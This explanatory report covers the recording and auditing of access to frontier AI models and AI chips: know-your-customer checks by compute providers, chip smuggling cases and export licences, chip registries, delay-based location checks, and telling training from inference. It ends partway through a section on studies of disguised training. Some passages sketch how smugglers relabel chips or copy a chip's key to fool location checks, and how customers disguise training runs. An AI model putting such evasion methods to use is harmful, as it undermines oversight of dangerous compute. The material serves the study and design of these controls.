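# Logging and auditing who accesses powerful AI models and computing hardware

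## What would be recorded, and what is the record for?

The most capable AI models run on specialised chips, tens of thousands of them to a data centre, and most people use the models over the internet. Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed keeping records of access to the models and chips, and some of those records now exist. They cover sales of the chips, rentals of their computing power (usually shortened to compute), and use of the finished models. Most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

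The vocabulary comes from older trades. Know your customer, or KYC, began as a duty on banks. Before a US bank opens an account, it has to collect and verify at least a name, address, date of birth and identification number. According to Moody's *KYC in context*, KYC also covers who owns or controls a corporate customer, and continues for as long as the bank keeps the customer. An access log is a time-stamped record of who used something and how. For example, the log from an electronic office lock might show that badge 4471 opened the third floor at 07:52. An audit is a check on a record by somebody other than its keeper, as when an outside accountant counts the boxes in a warehouse and compares the count with the books.

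### From the chip maker to the user

Up to seven parties stand between the chip factory and an answer on a screen. Each could log something.

| Party | An event it could log | Who else sees the event |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sale of a batch: type, quantity, serial numbers, buyer | The server seller |
| Server seller | Delivery of assembled servers to an address | The data centre, and customs if the servers cross a border |
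| Data centre | Installation of the servers, power drawn, who occupies the space | The compute provider (often the same company) |
| Compute provider, which rents out computing power | A rental: account, payment, number and type of chips, hours | The AI developer that rents |
| AI developer | A request to the model: account, time, length, text, answer | The account holder, often an intermediary |
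| Intermediary: a reseller, cloud platform or application | The end customer's login and request, before it passes the request on | The final user |
| Final user | What became of the answer | Often nobody |

Each party knows who it deals with directly, but not much about anyone further along the chain. A server seller's records show which data centre took delivery, but not who will rent the machines two years later. But under a US export rule of November 2026, the government expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those records include whether companies based in China and certain other countries own or control the data centre's customers.

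Researchers have paid the most attention to the middle of the chain, the compute providers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these providers are the natural record keepers because they are far fewer than banks, each serves several AI firms, and they already collect much of the data for billing. The paper draws on privacy policies from large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers, which ended in February 2024. Providers held customers' names, addresses, card details and IP addresses. They also recorded the hardware each customer requested, the hours of use, and measurements such as power consumption and traffic between machines. They typically could not inspect customers' code and data, by design.

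The chain often has fewer than seven links. Some AI developers own their data centres, in which case no rental takes place and no other company has an invoice that could be used to check the developer's account. Heim and colleagues want such internal use to count as a rental, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by declining to call itself a customer. That would settle who has to keep the record, but there would still be no independent record to check it against.

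Access is harder to record when people don't log in to a model directly. Customers' software usually reaches a model through an API, the interface that carries requests to the provider's machines. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points out that a company's staff may use a model through internal tools or autonomous agents that call the API for them, so a list of direct logins does not cover everyone with access. With an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, the developer's log does not record use after the download. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling model use. It bases the ratings on large commercial providers and treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage.

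### Identity, entitlement, activity and content

People who discuss access records tend to conflate four kinds of information: who someone is (identity), whether they may have access (entitlement), what they did (activity), and what they and the model wrote to each other (content). An office door with a badge reader illustrates the differences. The log records that the door was opened and which badge opened it, but the badge identifies the person who entered only if nobody lent it out. Someone else keeps the list of who is allowed in, and no log records what people read once inside.

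A provider can know who a customer is without knowing whether they are entitled to access, because the rule may depend on a fact that nobody collected. For example, a provider can verify a company's name and registered address without learning who ultimately owns it. In June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals from two models made by the AI developer Anthropic, the company cut off every customer rather than sort them by nationality. An authorized request also doesn't establish who sent it, because an API key works like a password and the server accepts it from anyone who sends it.

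A record can also show what a customer is doing without showing the content of the work. A compute provider can probably tell from the number of chips, the steadiness of the load and the pattern of traffic that a customer is training a large model (the long computation that produces it) rather than running inference (using the finished model to answer requests). Heim and colleagues think this is feasible at large scale without reading any of the customer's data. But these signals do not show what data went into the model or what the customer wants it for. Conversely, a developer could hold the full text of an alarming conversation and be able to link it only to a throwaway email address.

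These parts of a compute provider's record also differ in reliability. Heim and colleagues warn that customers, who supply most of the identity data, can fake much of it. They say customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the figures for hardware and hours, which the provider's own systems generate. Those figures are the most dependable part of the record, but they don't identify anyone on their own.

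Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation in its plan for preventing misuse of very capable models. Access restrictions confine a dangerous capability to vetted groups of users, while monitoring uses automated classifiers or human reviewers of the model's output to detect attempts to get at the capability improperly. Vetting doesn't stop an approved user from later turning to fraud, and monitoring can stop a fraudulent request without anyone learning who sent it. Each can still inform the other. For example, the paper suggests restricting users who often trigger the monitors.

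### What the record is for

A log's purpose determines what it must contain and how quickly someone must read it. Proposals often name several purposes with conflicting requirements.

**Enforcing a restriction** takes fairly little data, but the data has to be checked before access begins. The record must hold a verified identity, the attribute the rule depends on (ownership, nationality or location), and the decision to admit or refuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm the notice before releasing the chips. A delay of a few days does little harm in that scheme, but a request through an API can't wait that long, so software has to make the check. One check is not always enough, because under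 the November 2026 rule, chips already in a foreign data centre can come under a new licence requirement if the data centre starts to serve a restricted customer.

**Tracing a harm to its author** starts with a fraud or cyberattack that has already happened. The log must connect a particular output to a request, the request to an account, and the account to a person. The provider usually has to keep some content, because without it an investigator has little evidence for matching the output to the request. Keeping the log long enough matters more than being able to read it quickly. If the provider deletes its logs after a month and the victim notices the harm after three, investigators have no record to trace. Heim and colleagues compare these logs to the records that financial and telecommunications firms already keep for law enforcement. They add that people who use compute unlawfully may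 not keep adequate records of their own, so they argue that the law should require providers to keep them.

**Evidence for investigators** has to meet a higher standard than a lead. A log that points to a suspect may still fail in court if its keeper could have edited it, so the record needs some proof that it hasn't been altered, and times precise enough to line up with other evidence. Investigators can wait days or weeks for the record as long as the provider immediately protects the relevant part from routine deletion. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask for high-level figures on compute use, while the detailed records would stay confidential unless they were needed for enforcement or a court case.

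**Early warning of large AI projects** requires a record of the type and number of chips, how they are connected, the hours rented, and the legal entity behind the rental. It doesn't require conversations or the names of ordinary users. Multiplying the capacity of a rented cluster by the length of the rental gives an upper limit on the size of any single job the customer could have run on it. Someone should read these records before a training run starts, or at the latest while it is running. Summaries of the same figures can also inform policy, for instance on which sectors or researchers lack compute, and reading those is not urgent.

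This kind of warning has a serious weakness because developers can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari illustrates this with hypothetical figures for a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts when used. An alarm set at 10^26 would miss the second project, which uses 100 times less training compute.

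**Deterrence** is the purpose with the least evidence behind it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists it among the functions of verifying agreements between states, but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. The exact contents of the log probably matter less for deterrence than whether would-be violators expect somebody to read it and be able to find them. This doesn't require reading every line. Heim and colleagues propose spot checks for less risky activities and compare them to selective tax audits. But a log won't deter people who know that nobody reads it. Deterrence also depends on identity, which is the part of the record that customers can most easily fake, and a user with a false identity has little reason to worry about the log.

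### A purchase and a continuous service

When a company buys a server, the seller can check the paperwork once and record the buyer, the date, the delivery address and the machine's serial number. If the buyer resells the machine, the record goes out of date, but the machine still exists and an inspector can in principle go and look at it.

When a customer rents compute, the chips stay in the provider's racks and the customer sends them instructions, possibly from another country and perhaps for months. At any point the customer can start a different kind of job or let someone else use the account. A seller can record a chip sale in one complete entry, but a rental produces entries for as long as it lasts, and a check on one day's user does not cover whoever uses the account the next day.

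US export law long treated this difference as decisive. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) quotes earlier guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, that put providing computing capacity outside the export regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. In the mid-2020s, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026). The November 2026 rule is a response to that practice.

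### A few transactions or ordinary use

The main disagreement is about coverage. Some proposals confine records to a small number of high-risk transactions, and others extend them to ordinary use.

Heim and colleagues take the narrow position. They want to scrutinize customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and leave individuals and small firms alone. Lennart Heim and one of those colleagues, Janet Egan, had already proposed KYC for large-scale compute in 2023. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also describes a scheme that would at first cover only large training runs. Having few customers makes it possible to check each one thoroughly, even by commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners, as banks sometimes do. The customers would also mostly be companies, which have less protection than people under data protection law. Developers can also limit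 screening to certain users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework that mentions KYC screening only for "users with high output needs".

The first argument for wider coverage is that a customer can evade a size threshold by splitting a large job among several providers and staying below the limit at each. Heim and colleagues concede the problem and compare it with bank customers who break up a payment to avoid an automatic report. Ansari goes further, arguing that if capability increasingly comes from how people use a model, regulation should cover individual requests. KYC would then have to handle a huge number of API calls, many of them generated by programs, instead of a few identifiable customers running long jobs.

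Some proposals include both broad and narrow requirements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require identity checks only for users above a compute threshold, yet would have cloud providers log all access and usage and link it to individual identities. It is hard to see how providers could do this for customers they haven't identified. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on AI agents that buy and sell on their own, offers a broad version and a light one. In the broad version, every agent that takes economically significant actions would have to register and show credentials whenever it transacts. The light version could limit this requirement to fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. The rationale is that banks already face stricter know-your-customer (KYC) requirements than coffee shops.

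What should be recorded depends largely on how much compute or how many requests a person needs to do serious harm. If the answer is a great deal, a record of the largest customers will include most of the people who could do it. If a few hundred ordinary requests are enough, that record will miss them, and a record wide enough to include them will also hold the conversations of a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong, which raises the privacy objection.

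## How can sales of AI chips be recorded and the chips traced?

The first sale of a chip is easy to record, but keeping the record accurate is much harder as the chip passes to new owners and other countries.

### What a sale leaves on paper

Besides the invoice and the serial numbers, the seller often has a written promise from the buyer. For example, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte builds servers around chips from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, and makes its customers promise in writing not to divert the servers. Customs offices collect declarations that list the type, quantity and value of the goods and the parties involved, but usually not every chip's serial number. If the sale needs an export licence, the export authority (in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS) also holds an application that names the end user.

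Sales records can identify the first buyer of a chip without showing where it went next, as a case from November 2026 illustrates. Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, was in a data centre in Shanghai. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

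*Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* recounts that Bloomberg's reporters found the servers' serial numbers in Chinese financial documents, which are outside the export system. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of companies using up to $270 million of AI equipment to raise financing. A lender presumably wants to know exactly which machines secure its loan, so it has a reason to record serial numbers that a customs officer can ignore.

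Chips tend to become hard to trace at a few predictable points. During assembly, the chip maker has the chip's serial number and the server company has the server's, and the two records can be linked only if someone notes which chips went into which server. Resale also makes tracing harder, because the first buyer's promise doesn't automatically bind the second buyer. Reuters found in 2024 that Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro through local resellers. Under a lease, the owner on paper may be a finance company that has never seen the machine. When a data-centre company goes bankrupt, an administrator or lender sells the hardware to whoever pays, and the company that gave the original assurances ceases to exist.

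Smugglers can create that last situation deliberately. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on compute governance, describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, so every document up to that point can be accurate. It then relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

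### How many chips are smuggled

Public estimates of chip smuggling are mostly given in dollars. They are based on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, so they exclude undetected smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, according to Transformer's 2025 article. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 25,000 to 40,000 chips. Grunewald says single shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. These figures may overlap, so adding them up could count some smuggling twice.

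In the largest prosecution so far, the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. One of the accused is a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker. If the charges are true, the smuggling involved an insider at a company that would normally help keep the record, and a rule that relies on sellers' paperwork offers little protection against that. An indictment from November 2025 concerned chips that allegedly went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Indictments are allegations, and they don't establish how many chips arrived.

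### The licence for five countries

The US government responded to this traffic with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips and servers to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS said these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). According to National Law Review, the four Southeast Asian countries had regularly become top-ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies.

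BIS reviews applications case by case and considers each country's own export controls and its cooperation with the bureau. No licence is necessary if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but these shipments still require a monthly report to BIS, due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns this duty to the recipient in its opening summary but to the exporter in its detailed account. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also contains a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Another requirement applies worldwide to chips bound for data centres that provide a lot of remote computing power to Chinese companies.

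The main gain for record-keeping is that the government learns the end user's name before the shipment leaves, or within weeks of it if the recipient is American, instead of asking the seller for its files once a rack has turned up in Shanghai. But a licence and a monthly report cover only the delivery, not where the chips go afterwards. If the Malaysian customer in the Gigabyte case had applied under this rule with a plausible business plan, BIS would have known its name, but the rack could still have been moved after delivery.

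Sellers object that the rule treats a whole region as suspect. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, though he was "all for it" if it got products into the right hands. The rule does seem disruptive. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Meanwhile, Malaysia's trade minister urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, which suggests that an importing country can't rely on its own customs records for this.

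### A chip registry

A registry would track each chip for its whole life, much like a register of cars or firearms.

1. The chip maker gives each chip a unique identifier. A printed number is a poor one, since smugglers relabel chips. Modern AI chips can do better, because they hold a secret key and can prove their identity by signing a message with it.
2. At the first sale, the maker enters the owner and the site where the chip will operate.
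3. When the chip changes hands, seller and buyer both report the transfer, and the keeper of the registry follows up if the reports don't match. For a leased chip, the entry names both the owner and the operator. In a bankruptcy, the administrator takes over the duty to report.
4. The owner reports chips that break, burn or vanish. This step needs some proof, such as handing in the remains, or else "destroyed" becomes the easiest way to take a chip off the books.
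5. Inspectors visit sites at short notice and check that the chips on the list are there.

In theory, the registry would close most of the gaps described above. It depends on owners telling the truth in steps 3 and 4, and step 5 gives them a reason to. It would also start with a backlog, because transfers of chips already sold have gone unreported for years.

### What a random inspection can find

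Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose the registry lists N = 10,000 chips in one country and m = 200 of them, a share p of 2%, are gone. The inspectors draw n chips at random from the list and go to find each one. The chance that they happen to draw only chips that are still in place is C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If the sample is small compared with the list, this is very close to (1 − p)^n. So the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about

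1 − (1 − p)^n

For n = 100 and p = 0.02, that is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%.

| Chips checked | Chance of detection if 2% are missing | Chance of detection if 0.1% are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A sample of 150 works about as well for a list of a million chips as for one of 10,000, provided the same share is missing. If inspectors check 150 chips and find none missing, they can be about 95% confident that less than 2% of the chips on the list are missing. For a worldwide registry, though, the number of missing chips matters more than the share, because 2% of a million is 20,000 chips, enough for a very large data centre. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips out of a million with the same confidence, inspectors would have to check about 3,000.

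Finding missing chips in a sample also gives only a rough estimate of how many are missing overall. If 3 of 150 sampled chips are missing, the best estimate for the whole list is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.5% to nearly 6%. The inspectors would know that something was wrong but would have to go back for a proper count.

The formula assumes that inspectors pick individual chips at random from the whole list, which may mean visiting dozens of sites. Checking whole racks at a few sites would require less travel, but it is less likely to reveal smuggling, because smuggled chips often travel by the rack. Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 139 racks of 72, and three racks are missing. Inspectors who pick ten racks at random check 720 chips but have only about a 20% chance of picking a missing rack. They would be more likely to find a chip missing if they checked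 100 chips picked at random from the whole list.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspections are slow, and a chip can be moved the day after one. Location verification is meant to do part of the inspector's job over the network. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

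Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server's message after t milliseconds, it is at most 300 × t/2 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. For example, if a chip that should be in southern Malaysia replies to a landmark server in Singapore after 6 milliseconds, it is within 900 km of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is well over 1,500 km away. The reply time therefore shows that the chip is not in mainland China, without relying on the owner's paperwork.

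The calculation almost always overestimates the chip's distance, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond of such delay adds 150 km to the radius, so a fast reply is stronger evidence of the chip's location than a slow one. If the same chip answers after 40 milliseconds because the network is congested, it could be anywhere within 6,000 km, a circle that includes both Malaysia and Shanghai. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply narrows the area. Adding landmark servers in other cities also helps, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

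To show that a chip is within 50 km of a server, its reply has to arrive within a third of a millisecond, including the time taken to sign it, and ordinary networks can't reliably deliver replies that fast. Reply times can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it will be difficult to tell from them which side of the Chinese–Vietnamese border a chip is on.

A smuggler can't make a distant chip look near by slowing replies or relaying messages, since both add delay. But the smuggler can extract the chip's secret key and put a copy in a machine near the landmark server, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet so that it doesn't reply. A missing reply is informative only to someone with a list of the chips that should reply, so location verification needs a chip registry.

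A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a company in Beijing rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia the whole time. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out the same limit in NVIDIA's own tool.

### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates which country a chip is in, partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Customers would install it by choice, according to TechInformed's summary. It became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds"), so that these companies can verify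 the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. NVIDIA also said that it would continue to check shipments at customers' sites.

The software is a small program on the server that collects readings such as temperature, power and errors and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change the machine's settings, and is publishing the source code so that customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on demand, the software also uses attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 chips that vendors have sold openly at a market in Shenzhen.

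The description doesn't explain how the software determines location, and NVIDIA hasn't given a timetable for the new requirement or said how audits will check location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA also hasn't disclosed a penalty for providers that refuse. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, compared with the hundreds of thousands NVIDIA runs in its own cloud. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so it may not cover a shell company that never claimed to be one.

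The Chip Security Act, still a bill as of early December 2026, would turn some of this into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. In November the Senate's annual defence bill included it, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Congress still had to pass that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

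Accounts of what the Act requires differ. Its sponsors describe mandatory location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms. That version gave the Commerce Department a year to write rules for reporting unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user, and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of them to protect American competitiveness. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes the December text as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Under that wording, a company could perhaps comply by keeping a careful inventory list, without any signal from the chip.

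Some of NVIDIA's arguments against such measures now look weaker. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He later argued that a 72-chip rack would be hard to smuggle because of its size and weight, but Bloomberg reported that a rack of that type was in Shanghai. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100 chips, however, and NVIDIA now promotes to its customers a tool that can establish where a chip is. Tracking chips on cooperating customers' machines is easier than tracking them reliably when a smuggler is trying to prevent it, so part of this objection still stands.

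NVIDIA's other complaint concerned trust. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." A foreign buyer might hesitate over hardware that reports to an American company. The best reply is that the tracking need not be secret or do anything beyond tracking. Customers can read the published code, and a chip that answers a timed challenge reveals its identity and rough distance but not its owner's data. That won't reassure a buyer who objects to NVIDIA or the US government knowing where its chips are, because that is the purpose of the tracking.

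People can also report parts of a chip's journey that no machine recorded. A warehouse worker who saw a rack being relabelled, for example, would know what neither Gigabyte's files nor the documents in Shanghai could show. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a separate bill that the US Senate has passed, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information and require BIS to start investigating any credible report within 60 days.

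## What can a cloud provider record about the customers who rent its chips?

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. The compute provider that rents out the chip knows more, because it has to measure the customer's usage and bill for it.

### KYC for the largest rentals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest AI customers. The scheme would cover any customer that used at least roughly as much compute as went into GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a company working at that scale could afford to comply. Only a handful of models were that large at the time. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly,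 and might lower it if better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute.

A provider can't be sure in advance how much compute a customer will use. Orders for thousands of chips go through a sales team, so the provider usually knows about a large project beforehand. For other customers, it would keep a running total of the compute they use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

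The provider would first check the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members. It would also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over it or holds at least 25% of it. For each owner it would record name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number, and check the details against official registries. If five partners held 20% each, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to rely on the vaguer test of control.

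The customer would also say roughly what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer sublet it to. The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as activity typical of training when the customer had said it was only running a finished model.

Most of this would stay in the provider's files. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined. Egan and Heim's suggestions for the profile include:

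- a place on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions
- owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern
- large flows of data to or from such a country
- money of unclear origin
- a request for far more compute than today's best models need.

The provider would record each time it granted or refused compute above the threshold, and the government could order it to pause or end a customer's access.

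Egan and Heim also want real penalties for providers that ignore the rules, citing the history of banking. US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

### Finer control than a ban on sales

One argument for the scheme is that a government can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. Once a chip has left the country, the seller can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider can end a customer's access and knows how much computing power each customer is using, so a rule could leave small users in China alone and stop only the largest projects.

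A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further and cut off remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban because it would cost American cloud companies business and push Chinese developers to build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere.

The argument is convincing for the chips but less so for the models that customers train on them. A provider can stop a training run partway through by cutting off the customer, but once the customer has downloaded the finished model, cutting off access doesn't bring it back. Cutting off access therefore works only if somebody notices the run while it is under way.

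### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues expanded the idea in 2024 into four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers protect their customers' models from theft with guards, locks and firewalls. Their current measures are probably good enough against opportunists, but not against government-backed hackers. As record keepers, they store information that they mostly collect already. As verifiers, they check what customers tell them. For example, if a customer said it had trained several small models, the provider would check that it hadn't instead trained one large model that the law required it to report. As enforcers, they limit or refuse access. A provider might withhold its chips until a developer proved that it had notified the government of a large training run.

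The paper treats enforcement separately from verification because the reason for cutting off a customer may come from a law enforcement agency rather than the provider's own checks. Providers already close customers' accounts routinely, but blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data.

Heim and colleagues list what providers hold and how easily a customer could falsify or disguise it:

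| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers have it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | ID documents, phone numbers, bank and tax details, IP addresses, time zone, type of device | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| The cluster as a whole | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
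| Each machine | How busy the chips' cores are, how fast data moves in and out of their memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

From the three middle rows, a provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used and what kind of work it was doing.

### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues call the first of these estimates compute accounting. The basic calculation is

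operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform per second if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting.

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an NVIDIA H100 in a number format common in training. The provider can work out from the bill that the chips could perform at most 20,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation, they would have performed about 6.9 × 10^25.

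Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. The customer in the example could have crossed that line under the upper limit but not under the more realistic estimate, so the provider would need to know the utilisation before accusing the customer. If the customer kept renewing the rental, it would reach 50% of the threshold on day 73, 80% on day 116 and the threshold itself on day 145.

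Small differences in the assumptions change the result. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 operations. At the peak speed in the example above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so 38,000 would be enough. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A rule that relies on this calculation has to specify which speed to use.

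Providers can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Counters on each chip record the work it does, and the traffic between chips and between machines gives a second estimate. If a customer rents the bare machine and installs all the software itself, the provider may not be able to read the counters, but it can still measure power and network traffic. Power is a rough guide, because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

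Even an exact count of the operations a customer has used doesn't show how many went into training its largest model. Developers run many experiments before and during a project, and Egan and Heim note that the total may be two to four times what the actual training took. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. Or it may have trained no model and used all the operations to answer users' requests.

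### Telling training from inference

Workload classification is meant to settle that last question using differences in the computation. In training, the chips first run a batch of data through the model (the forward pass). They then calculate how each of the model's parameters contributed to its errors (the backward pass), and finally adjust the parameters (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much as running only the forward pass on it.

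Training and inference produce different patterns in the chip activity, power draw and network traffic that a provider can record. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant level for weeks, while the load from inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users. During training, power draw drops briefly at each optimiser update, when the chips mostly move data in and out of memory. Machines that train a model together exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, while those that serve a model to the public constantly receive requests and send out answers.

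Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list its clusters that are large enough to train a frontier model, since it can ignore customers on smaller ones. It would then run known jobs on those clusters, record the signals, and use the recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer rents such a cluster, the provider would ask what the customer plans to run, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and follow up if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

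According to a paper written in early 2024, the best comparable classifiers at the time were about 95% accurate at telling different kinds of AI models apart, in experiments where nobody was trying to hide anything. The paper warned that a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### How accurate it is

Two studies from 2026 tested the harder case, in which the customer disguises its training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters that NVIDIA chips already have, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. In 421 of these, they tried to make training look like something else. The others included ordinary training, inference, rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

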